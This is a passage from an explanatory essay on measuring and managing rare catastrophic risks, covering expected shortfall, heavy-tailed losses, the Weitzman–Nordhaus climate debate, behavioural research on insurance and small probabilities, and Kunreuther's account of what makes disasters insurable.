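One can think of η as a reserve the company sets aside. For each possible reserve, the analyst calculates the average amount by which losses would exceed it, divides that by 0.01, and adds the reserve. The lowest total is the expected shortfall. For the plant, the total is $118 million with no reserve. With a reserve of $1 million, it is $1 million + $108 million = $109 million. A reserve of $10 million also gives $109 million, and one of $20 million gives $118 million.

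The method is useful when a company has many possible combinations of investments or safeguards and wants the one with the smallest expected shortfall. A computer can search for that combination and find its value at risk in the same calculation. A low expected shortfall also guarantees a low value at risk, because the average of the worst 1% of losses can't be below the point where the worst 1% begins.

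There is a trap in the definition. Many texts define expected shortfall as the average of all losses at or above the value at risk. The tutorial does so, and so do Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems. For a smooth curve this gives the right answer. But at the plant, 10% of years cost $1 million or more, so the shortcut averages over the worst 10% of years instead of the worst 1%:

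$1.18 million / 0.10 = $11.8 million

This is about a ninth of the correct figure. The shortcut also brings back the problem with diversification, giving $11.8 million for each plant and about $110 million for both together.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, dealt with losses that come in jumps like this, which are common in practice because analysts often work from a list of scenarios or a limited sample. Their version of expected shortfall is coherent. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, describe expected shortfall in general as a weighted average of the value at risk and the losses beyond it. For the plant's worst 5% of years, four-fifths of the weight goes to the $1 million fires and one-fifth to the $109 million average of the larger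 losses, which gives an expected shortfall of $22.6 million.

Expected shortfall is hard to estimate here because it depends almost entirely on an explosion, which the company has never seen. The explosion contributes $100 million of the $109 million. If its chance were 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a warehouse fire fell slightly to keep the total at 1%, the expected shortfall would be $208 million. The value at risk would not change. It is easier to estimate mainly because it leaves out the size of extreme losses like the explosion.

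### One average for each band

Expected shortfall describes the worst years and leaves out the rest. The method that Haimes applied to the Moorefield flood plans fills this gap by reporting an average for each band of probability. He and Asbeck introduced it in *The Partitioned Multiobjective Risk Method* (1984), and the average for band i is:

fᵢ = E[L | L falls in band i]

"Multiobjective" means that the decision-maker treats each band as a separate goal and decides how much of one to give up for another.

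Suppose the company can afford only one of two safeguards. Sprinklers would prevent every small fire. Better tanks would cut the chance of an explosion by 9%, from 0.001 to 0.00091. Each would reduce the expected loss by $90,000 a year.

| Option | Average, all years | Best 90% of years | Next 9% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1.18 million | $0 | $1 million | $109 million |
| Sprinklers | $1.09 million | $0 | $0 | $109 million |
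| Better tanks | $1.09 million | $0 | about $1 million | $100 million |

The sprinklers and the tanks are equally good when judged by expected loss. The bands show that the sprinklers don't reduce losses in the worst years, and that the tanks barely reduce them in the merely bad ones. A company that could easily pay for small fires would probably prefer the tanks. But if it judged its managers by value at risk at 99%, they would all buy sprinklers, because sprinklers reduce that figure from $1 million to zero and tanks leave it unchanged.

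The results depend on where the analyst puts the boundaries, as Stedinger and colleagues objected in their work on dams. The average loss at the unprotected plant is $22.6 million in the worst 5% of years, $109 million in the worst 1%, and $1 billion in the worst 0.1%. All three figures are correct, so the company should choose the bands before it compares the options. It can also publish the exceedance curve so that anyone who prefers other bands can calculate the averages for those.

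### Heavy tails

Every measure so far except value at risk and the exceedance probability involves an average, and averages are unreliable when one event can be larger than all the others combined.

The plant has the same problem that system B had in its trials. Its true average loss is $1.18 million a year, but a 100-year record would usually put the average near $180,000 if it contained no explosion and around $10.2 million if it contained one. The company would need about 72,000 years of data to bring the typical error down to about 10%.

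Insurers face the same difficulty with earthquakes, because recorded history is too short to estimate the average loss with reasonable accuracy. According to Kunreuther, this is why seismologists would like databases that cover 100 to 500 years. Even a fairly long record can badly understate possible losses. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $150 billion to $170 billion of economic losses in 2005, more than four times as much as the costliest American hurricane of the previous half-century.

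At least the plant has an average to estimate. Suppose its table went on forever, with each loss ten times as large and one-tenth as likely as the one before:

$1 million with probability 0.09, $10 million with 0.009, $100 million with 0.0009, $1 billion with 0.00009, and so on

Each row adds $90,000 to the expected loss and the rows never end, so the expected loss is infinite, and so is the expected shortfall. If the company estimated its average loss from its records, the estimate would tend to rise as the records grew longer and included larger disasters. The exceedance probabilities are still well defined, and value at risk at 99% is still $1 million.

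Statisticians call a tail *heavy* when the chance of a larger loss falls this slowly. A standard example is the Pareto distribution:

P(L ≥ x) = (x₀ / x)^a, for x ≥ x₀

Here x₀ is the smallest loss and a controls how fast the tail thins out. The average is infinite if a is 1 or less; otherwise it is a × x₀ / (a − 1). That is three times the smallest loss when a = 1.5 and eleven times when a = 1.1, and an analyst who has seen only a few large events may not be able to tell these two values of a apart. If a is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and even when the average is finite, the sample average approaches it very slowly as more losses are recorded.

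Real losses have a ceiling, since a company can't lose more money than exists. A ceiling keeps the expected loss finite, but the result depends on where the ceiling is. In the endless table, a ceiling of $1 billion gives an expected loss of $370,000, and a ceiling of $1 trillion gives $640,000.

### Weitzman's theorem and Nordhaus's reply

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change presents this problem in an extreme form. His "dismal theorem", from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), combines a heavy tail with a common assumption about how much money matters to poor people.

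The heavy tail comes from limited knowledge. Suppose that growth in people's consumption (what they buy and use) follows a bell curve, but economists have to estimate the curve's width from limited data. The true curve might be much wider than they estimate. Once they allow for this, extreme outcomes become much more likely than a bell curve would suggest, and the probability of an extreme outcome falls only as a power of its size.

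Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. In a standard formula, the value of an extra unit of consumption is C^(−η), where C is current consumption. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much when consumption halves and 10,000 times as much when it falls to one-hundredth of its original level.

If y is the change in the logarithm of consumption and today's consumption is 1, then C = e^y, and the expected value of an extra unit in the future is:

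E[e^(−ηy)]

As y becomes more negative, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power of |y|, so the expectation is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to guarantee the future one more unit of consumption.

Weitzman did not recommend this. He made the answer finite by adding a limit based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, much as economists put a value on reducing the risk of one death. Under the theorem, the answer grows without bound as this value rises. He concluded that, in practice, a cost-benefit analysis of climate change can depend mainly on its assumptions about extreme outcomes, about which economists know very little.

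William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built some of the best-known models of the costs of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be heavy, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If consumption can't fall below some minimum, or if there is a limit on how bad zero consumption can be, the expectation may be finite. He also objected that the theorem's assumptions imply that society would pay almost any price to remove a minute chance of a killer asteroid strike, and that people don't make decisions that way.

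I think Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions and is no reason to give up on cost-benefit analysis. Even so, Weitzman's practical point mostly still holds. Setting a minimum level of consumption gives a finite answer, but that answer can depend heavily on the minimum, and there is little evidence about where to set it. It is sensible to repeat the calculation with several minimums and report how much the answer changes.

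### Harms without a price

The plant's losses were all in dollars, so they were easy to add, multiply and average. Many serious harms have no agreed dollar value, and some measures work better than others without one.

| Measure | Result for the plant | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1.18 million | Amounts that can be averaged, and a finite average |
| Exceedance probability of $10 million | 0.01 | Only an order from less to more severe |
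| Value at risk at 99% | $1 million | Only an order from less to more severe |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | $109 million | Amounts that can be averaged, and a finite average in the tail |
| Partitioned method | $0, $1 million and $109 million | Amounts that can be averaged within each band |

The Wharton Risk Center notes that an exceedance curve can count deaths or cases of illness instead of dollars. Analysts can average those counts too. Harms such as a loss of privacy or damage to an institution's reputation are harder to average. Analysts can often rank these harms, for example from grade 1 to grade 5, but can't say that a grade 4 harm is twice as bad as a grade 2 harm.

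Averaging severity grades can rank systems differently depending on the numbers assigned to the grades. Suppose one system causes nine grade 1 harms and one grade 5 harm, for an average of 1.4. Another causes five grade 1 harms and five grade 2 harms, for an average of 1.5, so it looks slightly worse. If the five grades are relabeled 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their order stays the same, but the first system now averages 2.5 while the second still averages 1.5. The first system now looks worse, although the harms haven't changed.

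The share of harms at or above a given grade doesn't have this problem. Whatever the labels, 10% of the first system's harms are in the top grade and none of the second system's are. Srivastava recommends a version of this for AI systems. For harms without a numerical scale, he multiplies three probabilities:

P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × P(severity of at least k, given that harm)

If an AI agent fails at 1 in 100 tasks, its safeguards miss 1 in 20 of those failures, and 1 in 50 of the resulting harms are grade 4 or worse, the chance of such a harm is 1 in 100,000 tasks. Srivastava would use value at risk or expected shortfall only where there is a defensible distribution of losses. Without one, he asks for a severe but plausible scenario and an assessment of whether the organisation could withstand it. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether his overall method leads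 to better decisions, but this part of it rests on ordinary probability.

Someone still has to define each grade clearly enough that two people would give the same harm the same grade. If one safeguard makes grade 3 harms less likely and another makes grade 5 harms less likely, a manager can't choose between them from the probabilities alone. She also has to decide how many grade 3 harms she would accept to avoid one grade 5 harm.

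## How do people and organisations misjudge rare disasters?

An exceedance curve is only useful if the people who read it respond to the probabilities on it. Kunreuther and other researchers spent decades using surveys, auctions and simulated earthquakes to test whether people do. Many people treat a small probability as zero. Others worry so much about the disaster that they will pay almost as much to avoid a tiny chance of it as to avoid a large one.

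### Buying insurance because the neighbours did

In the 1970s, Kunreuther and several colleagues surveyed people about flood and earthquake insurance for the book *Disaster Insurance Protection* (1978). Buyers said their most important reason for buying was that someone else had done so. An economist might have expected them to compare the premium with the chance and size of a loss. In their later review of high-stakes decisions, Kunreuther and colleagues add that many of the first buyers knew little about what the cover cost or how likely a disaster was.

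People who copied a neighbour's decision about insurance were often copying a guess, so a whole street could end up insured, or uninsured, without anyone having looked up the odds of a disaster. Copying is sensible if the neighbour has studied the risk.

People also ignore probabilities even when the figures are available. The review describes a study by Huber, Wider and Huber (1997), who asked people to evaluate several risky managerial decisions. Only 22% asked for information about probabilities, so the rest had no figures to consider. The researchers gave another group precise probabilities and recorded them thinking aloud. Fewer than 20% of this group mentioned the word "probability", though someone can consider how likely a loss is without using that word.

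There is less evidence about organisations, and most of it comes from historical cases. Before the Bhopal accident, chemical firms thought such an accident so unlikely that they ignored the possibility. The review also cites a study of the Japanese navy's chief of staff in 1941. As the decision to attack the United States approached, his discussions with officials became more rhetorical and did less to bring different considerations together. Stress may explain the change, but one case can't show how often this happens.

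### An auction with poker chips

It is hard to prove that a homeowner has misjudged a flood, because nobody knows the exact chance of one. The economists and psychologists behind McClelland, Schulze and colleagues (1987), in *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites*, avoided this problem by using a bag of poker chips. (Superfund is the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites.)

Economics students at the University of Colorado took part in the experiment in groups of eight, and each student was given $10. Before each round, the experimenter showed the students 100 chips, some red and the rest white, and put them in a bag. If the experimenter then drew a white chip, everyone received $1. If the chip was red, every student without insurance lost $4.

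The eight students bid for four insurance policies. The four highest bidders each got one and paid the fifth-highest bid. This rule, known as a Vickrey auction, gives students no reason to bid less than they think the insurance is worth, because a winner's own bid doesn't set the price.

When at least 20 of the 100 chips were red, the average bid was close to the expected loss. With one red chip, the expected loss was 4 cents and the average bid was about two and a half times that. Few bids were close to that average. More than a quarter were zero, and the rest averaged a little over three times the expected loss.

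McClelland and his colleagues think people handle a small risk in two steps. They first decide whether it is worth thinking about at all. Those who decide that it isn't bid zero. The others start from the full loss of $4 and adjust their bid downwards to allow for the chance that it won't happen, but they stop too soon. If L is the loss and p is its probability, the average positive bid was roughly:

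bid = pL + 0.023 × (L − pL)

The students therefore covered 97.7% of the distance from the full loss to the expected loss. With 20 red chips, the remaining 2.3% adds about 7 cents to a correct bid of 80 cents, which hardly matters. With one red chip, it adds about 9 cents to a correct bid of 4 cents. When a loss is rare, a small error in the adjustment is therefore very large relative to the expected loss.

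The evidence for these mental steps comes from interviews with the students and a line fitted to six data points, so it is weaker than the evidence for the bids.

The researchers also tried a loss of $40, because people might not take a $4 loss seriously. The expected loss with one red chip was now 40 cents. The most common bid was about $1, and the second most common was zero. The published account, *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), reports that bids were still split this way over 50 rounds.

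Some students went through more than 100 draws. Those who always bought insurance paid about $100 in total to avoid an expected loss of about $40, and many of them went broke. Those who never bought it typically lost $40 once and finished well ahead. The 1987 draft concludes that ignoring such a risk is better than overestimating it, and that risk communication should encourage people to ignore comparable real risks.

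This advice doesn't apply to every rare disaster. A student who lost $40 could keep playing, but a family that loses an uninsured house may never recover. Paying two and a half times the expected loss could be reasonable for the family, even though it was a waste for the student.

### Do people overweight small probabilities or ignore them?

The zero bids seem to contradict prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of decisions under risk, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In the theory, people replace each probability p with a decision weight π(p), which is larger than p when p is small. For example, a person who treats a 1% chance as 2.5% would pay 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of losing $4.

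Barberis, of the Yale School of Management, says the dominant view among researchers is that people tend to overestimate the probability of a rare event and, once they are aware of the event, also give it too much weight in their decisions. This view doesn't fully explain Kunreuther's findings, because it implies that homeowners would buy too much flood insurance, and he did not find that.

In the poker chip experiment, the average bid with one red chip implies a weight of about 0.025, as prospect theory would predict. But about 26% of the bids imply a weight of zero, and the other 74% imply a weight of about 0.033. McClelland and colleagues conclude that the weight at low probabilities is an average of two very different kinds of behaviour and describes no typical person. Instead of using a weighting function, they would ask how many people consider the risk at all and how much those people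 will pay.

Kahneman and Tversky didn't claim that their function worked for very small probabilities. Erev, Glozman and Hertwig (2008) quote their 1992 warning that it is "not well-behaved near the endpoints" of 0 and 1.

Psychologists had already suggested that people ignore a risk when its probability is below some threshold, which is often called threshold neglect. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Traditional theory predicts the reverse, since insurance is most valuable against a loss that people can't afford. A threshold would explain the result, but so would people minding each extra dollar of loss less than the one before. The zero bids support the threshold explanation, because they became much more common as the probability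 fell, even though the loss stayed at $4.

Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, offer a more charitable explanation for why people don't insure. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort, so someone who suspects the chance is tiny may reasonably not bother, even when the insurance is a bargain. This could explain the behaviour of many homeowners, but not that of the students, who could see that one chip in 100 was red and still often bid zero.

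How people misjudge a rare disaster also depends on how they learn its probability. In *Human decision making in black swan situations* (2018), Perfors and Van Dam summarise research by Hertwig and colleagues (2004), who found that people generally overweight a small probability when someone describes it to them and underweight it when they learn it from experience.

Suppose a river has a 1% chance of flooding each year. Someone who lives beside it for 20 years has an 82% chance of never seeing a flood, and could then easily conclude that the river is safe. A neighbour who has seen one flood in those 20 years might put the annual chance at 1 in 20, which is five times too high. Most people will have seen no flood, so most will underestimate the danger.

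Floods and earthquakes are risks that people mainly judge from experience, so the difference helps to explain why so few people insure. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, cite an official estimate that only 17% of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance. (Some of the others may have known the risk perfectly well and been unable to afford the premium.)

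Both explanations are needed. The students who bid zero were told the exact odds, so lack of information can't explain their bids. But a fixed threshold doesn't explain why a homeowner ignores the risk of a flood for years and then starts worrying about it after a flood.

### Learning the wrong lesson

People might be expected to correct these mistakes as they gain experience. But rare events provide little feedback, and people often misread it.

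In the auctions with a $4 loss, the experimenters secretly controlled the draws so that all ten chips in the 1% rounds were white. The share of students who bid more than zero rose from 60% in the first of these rounds to 80% in the last. McClelland and colleagues attribute this rise to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a red chip is "due" after a long run of white ones. But over longer series of draws, they found a recency effect, in which students worried less during a run of white chips and more after a red one, even though the true probability stayed the same.

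Some residents of flood plains say they have just had their 100-year flood and so won't have another for a while, which is the gambler's fallacy. Others drop their flood insurance after several years without a flood because the last one no longer worries them.

A simulation by Meyer and Hutchinson shows how people can invest too little in protection that works. Participants decided how much to spend on protecting property against earthquakes. According to Kunreuther and colleagues, participants for whom protection did little good saw damage after an earthquake, assumed they hadn't spent enough, and went on to spend too much. Those for whom it worked well saw little damage, concluded that earthquakes weren't very dangerous, and spent too little.

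In both cases, the outcome had two possible explanations and the participants chose the wrong one. They could have avoided this mistake by comparing protected buildings with unprotected ones in the same earthquake. Similarly, if an organisation with an effective safety programme never has an accident, its managers can't tell from that alone whether the programme is working or was never necessary.

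### Telling one small probability from another

Even people who pay attention to small probabilities may be unable to tell them apart. A chance of 1 in 100,000 is ten times as large as 1 in a million, but both just sound small to most people.

In experiments reported in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave people information about the likelihood of a serious accident at a chemical plant and tested whether they could judge the relative safety of different plants. They also compared the plants' risks with others, such as the risk of dying in a car accident.

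They concluded that a probability isn't enough and that people need fairly rich information about its context. People need to see where the plant's risk falls among the probabilities of other scenarios, and those scenarios have to evoke their own feelings of risk. Most people have some feeling for how dangerous driving is, for example. If they learn that living near a plant is much less dangerous than driving and somewhat more dangerous than another familiar activity, they have a rough idea of how much to worry.

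The three researchers explain their results with *evaluability*, an idea from the psychologist Christopher Hsee. People give little weight to a number when they don't know what would count as high or low. A house hunter can judge a price because she has seen other prices, but she has probably never seen another plant's accident probability to compare with the one she is given.

Kunreuther and colleagues describe an experiment by Slovic and colleagues in which one group said how much they valued airport safety equipment that would save 150 lives. Other groups valued equipment that would save only a percentage of the 150, from 85% to 98%. Every group given a percentage above 90% valued the equipment more than the group told it would save all 150. "98%" sounds close to perfect, while "150 lives" has no obvious maximum to compare it with. Each person saw only one option, and presumably nobody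 who saw both would prefer to save fewer people.

Perfors and Van Dam tested smaller probabilities than most laboratory studies do. They gave each of 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per 1,000, and asked them to choose between two gambles. The riskier gamble always offered a larger gain and a small chance of losing everything.

One group chose between a safer gamble with no chance of a loss and a riskier one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing every point, and slightly preferred the safer gamble. For the other group, the chances of losing everything were 1 in 10,000 and 15 in 10,000, and most people strongly preferred the riskier gamble. They seem to have treated the two chances as equal and chosen the gamble with the larger gain, even though one chance was 15 times the other.

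This was a good choice for some participants, because anyone with fewer than 5,000 points would earn more on average from the riskier gamble. Perfors and Van Dam therefore ran a second experiment in which the chances of losing everything were about ten times as large, and the safer gamble was much better on average for everyone. People who could lose everything with either gamble still preferred the riskier one, but only by a small margin.

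The number of points participants stood to lose made no clear difference in either experiment. People may respond to the words "lose everything" more than to the amount, or the participants may not have cared much, because even the luckiest had only 70 cents in starting points to lose. Any study of this kind has the same weakness, because an experimenter can't ethically threaten people with a real catastrophe.

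Participants also chose a policy for 2,000 plays, over which small chances add up. In the first experiment, a gamble with a 15 in 10,000 chance of total loss would wipe out a player's points at least once in 95% of such series. The safer gamble, with a 1 in 10,000 chance, would do so in 18%. People were more cautious when choosing for 2,000 plays, but those whose gambles both carried a chance of total loss still slightly preferred the riskier one.

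Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, ran an insurance experiment with large amounts of money and very small probabilities. Even with these larger stakes, many people would still pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. Raising an ambiguous probability by a factor of 1,000 had almost no effect on what people would pay, and how worried they felt predicted it much better.

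### When people overreact

Worry also explains the opposite failure, in which people spend far too much to reduce a very small risk. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, call this *probability neglect*. People focus on a frightening outcome and stop asking how likely it is.

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median person offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, although the second risk was 99 times as large. When the penalty was losing $20, the offer for the 99% chance was about 18 times the offer for the 1% chance. People can use probabilities, but they do so much better when the outcome provokes little emotion.

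Zeckhauser and Sunstein then asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read a plain description. Others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The results from Harvard were:

| Risk removed | Plain description: mean (median) | Vivid description: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |
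| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25) | $211 ($200) |

With the plain description, students paid about four times as much on average to remove a risk that was ten times as large. With the vivid description, they paid nearly the same for both. At these prices, 100,000 people at the higher risk would together pay $25 million to prevent one expected case of the vividly described cancer, while a million people at the lower risk would pay $211 million.

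Each group had 13 to 20 students, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study. An earlier small version at the University of Chicago found the same pattern, with medians of $100 and $25 for the two risks when the description was plain and $100 for both when it was vivid.

Vivid descriptions can even make people value narrow insurance more than broader insurance that includes the same coverage. In a 1993 study that Kunreuther wrote with Eric Johnson and others, people offered more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered every cause, including terrorism.

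Anger has a similar effect to fear. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe research on two sources of radiation, nuclear waste and radon, a natural gas that can collect in basements. People reacted to the waste the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, but they reacted differently to these two risks when the source was radon. Outrage at the waste increased their concern by about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in the risk. Showing people how the risk compared with normal levels, the kind of comparison that Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman recommend, helped only modestly, and outrage still had nearly the effect of a 2,000-fold increase.

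These reactions can be expensive, or even dangerous. During the sniper attacks around Washington, DC, in October 2002, some people drove long distances to Virginia to buy petrol, which probably put them at greater risk than filling up at home. McClelland and colleagues report that property values in Mammoth, a ski area in California, fell substantially after officials warned of possible volcanic activity, even though the officials had clearly explained that the chance of a large eruption was minute.

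Governments may overreact because the public demands it and because officials get credit for doing something. Zeckhauser and Sunstein think spending on airport security was out of proportion to the danger it removed. They allow that visible precautions can have some value if they reassure people, much as the sound of police horses at night does.

It is hard to be certain that a particular reaction was excessive. McClelland and his colleagues found that residents near a hazardous waste site in Monterey Park, California, were split much as the students were, with some unconcerned and others very worried. The researchers knew how many red chips were in the bag, so they could tell that the students had overpaid. They admitted that they couldn't judge the residents' reactions this way, because the site might turn out to be as dangerous as the worried ones feared.

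Giving extreme events a lot of attention may also be a sensible use of limited time. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu point out in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that people can think about only a few possible outcomes before they have to decide, so it makes sense to focus on the ones that would matter most. However, this means that terrorism and similar dangers sway their decisions too much.

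A homeowner who bids nothing for flood insurance and a resident who would pay anything to remove a waste site are therefore both responding very little to how likely harm is. Whether someone ignores a danger or panics about it depends a lot on whether something has recently reminded them of it.

### Six biases

In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Robert Meyer and Kunreuther sort the reasons why people prepare badly for disasters into six biases:

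- *Myopia*: they look only a short way ahead, so the cost of protection seems larger than its benefits.
- *Amnesia*: they soon forget how bad the last disaster was.
- *Optimism*: they believe that the next one won't happen to them.
- *Inertia*: they stick with what they are already doing when they aren't sure what to do.
- *Simplification*: they consider only a few of the relevant facts.
- *Herding*: they copy other people.

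The list is more useful for diagnosing a bad decision than for predicting one. Someone who doesn't buy insurance could be showing any of the six biases, and each suggests a different remedy. A reminder of the last flood might help with amnesia but do nothing for a person copying uninsured neighbours.

### Does a longer time frame help?

One remedy is to state the probability over a longer period. If people ignore probabilities below a threshold, a larger number might get their attention. The plant with a 1 in 100 chance of an earthquake each year has a 22% chance of at least one over 25 years. (The October 2001 draft of the review by Kunreuther and colleagues gives this as "1 in 4".) The review reports that managers are far more likely to take the earthquake risk seriously when they hear the 25-year figure. It also cites a 1978 study in which people were more willing to wear seat belts after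 learning their chance of a serious accident over 50 years of driving instead of on each trip.

The method doesn't misstate the risk, but the choice of period greatly changes how large the risk looks. Chaudhry and colleagues note that a 1% annual chance of a flood is about 0.0027% a day and 26% over a 30-year mortgage. Over 200 years it is 87%, which would frighten most people but is of little use to someone who plans to move in ten years. The sensible choice is the period the decision covers, such as how long the homeowner expects to live in the house.

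Earlier research gave good reason to doubt that the effect would last. It had found that people start to ignore the probabilities they have read once they have their own experience. Homeowners usually renew flood insurance every year, and each year they also find out whether there was a flood. A homeowner might buy insurance after reading "26% over 30 years" and drop it after three years without a flood.

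Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther ran six experiments, with real money at stake, to test whether the period over which a probability is stated affects people's choices. People chose between a certain small loss, which is like paying a premium, and a gamble that might lose them much more. Some saw the probability of a loss over a single period, and others saw it over a longer one. Participants decided repeatedly and learned the outcomes as they went along. Those shown the longer period were more likely to choose the certain loss, and the size of this effect did not change when they decided from experience.

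Their experiments also separated the size of the probability from the length of the period. The annual risk is almost seven times as high when a 26% chance is spread over 30 years as when it is spread over 200. The larger probability was a strong reason for the effect. However, people became less sensitive to the size of the probability as the period grew longer, so extending the period further brings smaller gains.

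This is encouraging evidence that the effect persists when people choose repeatedly. It is weaker evidence that a sentence in an insurer's letter would still affect a homeowner ten years later, because the participants made their repeated choices in an experiment and not at yearly renewals. Describing a risk over a longer period also makes protection look better to everybody, including people who already pay too much for it. The students who bid $1 to avoid an expected loss of 40 cents would have done better if they had been shown a smaller probability.

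Kunreuther and his co-authors thought wording could reduce myopia but not eliminate it, especially among people who can't afford to pay for protection all at once, so they also recommended financial incentives.

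## What did Kunreuther propose for managing these risks?

Of the financial incentives, Kunreuther relied most on the insurance premium. If an insurer charges less for a safer building, the owner saves money every year, even if no disaster comes. In *The Role of Insurance in Reducing Losses from Extreme Events*, Kunreuther (2015) presents the factory mutuals of nineteenth-century New England as a model. In 1835, Zachariah Allen made his textile mill less likely to burn and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused, so Allen and other mill owners founded a company that insured only factories whose owners had taken precautions. The mutuals that followed inspected factories, cancelled the policies of high-risk ones and told their customers which lanterns to buy.

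Kunreuther thought that disaster insurance had stopped doing this job. To restore it, he first had to explain why insurers avoid catastrophes.

### What makes a risk insurable?

In 1998, Kunreuther gave two conditions that a risk must meet before insurers will cover it. Insurers must be able to estimate how often the event will happen and how much damage it will do. They must also be able to set a premium for each customer or class of customers, which requires knowing which customers are at greater risk.

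Fire meets both conditions. If 100,000 similar wooden houses suffer $20 million of fire damage in a year, the average is $200 a house. An insurer can start from that figure and charge more for a house far from a fire hydrant. Earthquakes are too rare for this, so insurers depend on catastrophe models and the exceedance curves they produce.

An insurer that fails the second condition can lose money even if it estimates the average loss correctly. Suppose half of a town's homeowners have a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100 and the other half have a 3 in 10 chance. The average expected loss is $20. If the insurer can't tell the two groups apart and charges everyone $20, most of the safer homeowners will decline, because their own expected loss is only $10. The riskier homeowners will buy, and the insurer will lose an average of $10 on each policy it sells them. Economists call this *adverse selection*.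 Insurers also lose money through *moral hazard*, when customers take less care because they are insured. A deductible, the first part of a loss that the customer pays herself, gives her a reason to stay careful.

A risk can meet both conditions and still go uninsured because the necessary premium is more than customers will pay. This often happens when losses are correlated. In the earlier example of a hurricane that does $100,000 of damage to every house once in 100 years on average, the expected loss is $1,000 a house each year. But the insurer must have $100,000 available for each house, nearly all of it from investors. If they want an extra 5% a year for putting their money at risk, the premium has to be about $5,700, before running costs. Ordinary fires strike one house at a time, so the insurer needs a much smaller reserve per house and can charge much closer to the expected loss.

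Regulators add to this pressure. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) point out in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* that regulators may look more closely at an insurer whose premiums exceed three times its surplus. An insurer near that threshold has a reason to charge more for uncertain risks or refuse them.

### What insurers charge for not knowing

Kunreuther and colleagues also wanted to know how the price changes when experts disagree about the probability, a situation economists call *ambiguity*. They sent hypothetical cases to actuaries, who calculate premiums, and to underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price. They also surveyed underwriters at reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

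One case was a factory that an earthquake might damage. Another was an underground tank of toxic chemicals that might leak. The best estimate in the cases below was a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 million, so the expected loss was always $10,000. The underwriters' average premiums were about:

| What the experts know | Leaking tank | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on the probability and the loss | $17,500 | $19,600 |
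| They disagree about the probability | $27,000 | $23,300 |
| They are unsure of the loss | $24,400 | $23,800 |
| Both | $32,300 | $29,400 |

The underwriters had instructions to leave expenses and profit out of their premiums. Even so, they wanted premiums at least 75% above the expected loss for these two risks when the experts agreed on everything. When the experts were unsure of both the probability and the loss, the underwriters wanted about three times the expected loss.

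The actuaries priced a warranty on 100,000 computers, each with a 1% chance of needing a $100 repair, so the expected loss was $1 per computer. When the computers were assumed to fail independently, the median price was $1.05 per computer if the experts agreed on the probability and $2 if they didn't. When the computers were assumed to either all fail or all work, the median price was $1.22 if the experts agreed and about $11 if they didn't.

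The $11 price is hard to justify. Ambiguity raised the price most when the computers would all fail together, but in that case there is only one event to insure. An insurer that gives equal weight to an expert who says 0.5% and another who says 1.5% faces the same 1% chance of paying $10 million as an insurer whose experts all say 1%. When failures are independent, a cautious insurer has good reason to charge more for ambiguity, because a mistake about the probability affects all 100,000 warranties.

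Some of the increase may come from counting the same uncertainty twice. One actuary started with an expected loss of $1,000, multiplied it by 100/70 and rounded the result up to $1,450. An underwriter who received only the final figure might add another margin. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested that actuaries show underwriters their adjustments, which would cost very little.

Some insurers won't quote a price at all. Six actuaries refused to insure the risks in the survey, and all six had received versions with ambiguous probabilities. In interviews, reinsurers said they would probably still write a policy if experts disagreed about the probability, perhaps at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they were missing an important fact.

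These results come from small groups. Although 40% of the actuaries replied, only 14 to 22 priced each version of the warranty, and each figure in the table comes from 23 to 32 underwriters. Only 9% of the reinsurers replied. The prices were also hypothetical, so respondents didn't risk losing customers by quoting too much.

Real insurance prices have moved much further. Before September 2001, O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterwards, insurers offered it $150 million of cover for $6.9 million a year. Kunreuther calculates that this premium would be fair if the airport could expect a terrorist attack about once every 22 years. The airport bought the cover because it couldn't operate without insurance.

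### A $10,000 investment

Kunreuther's first principle is that premiums should reflect risk, including the cost of the insurer's capital. A homeowner who reduces her risk should then get a discount.

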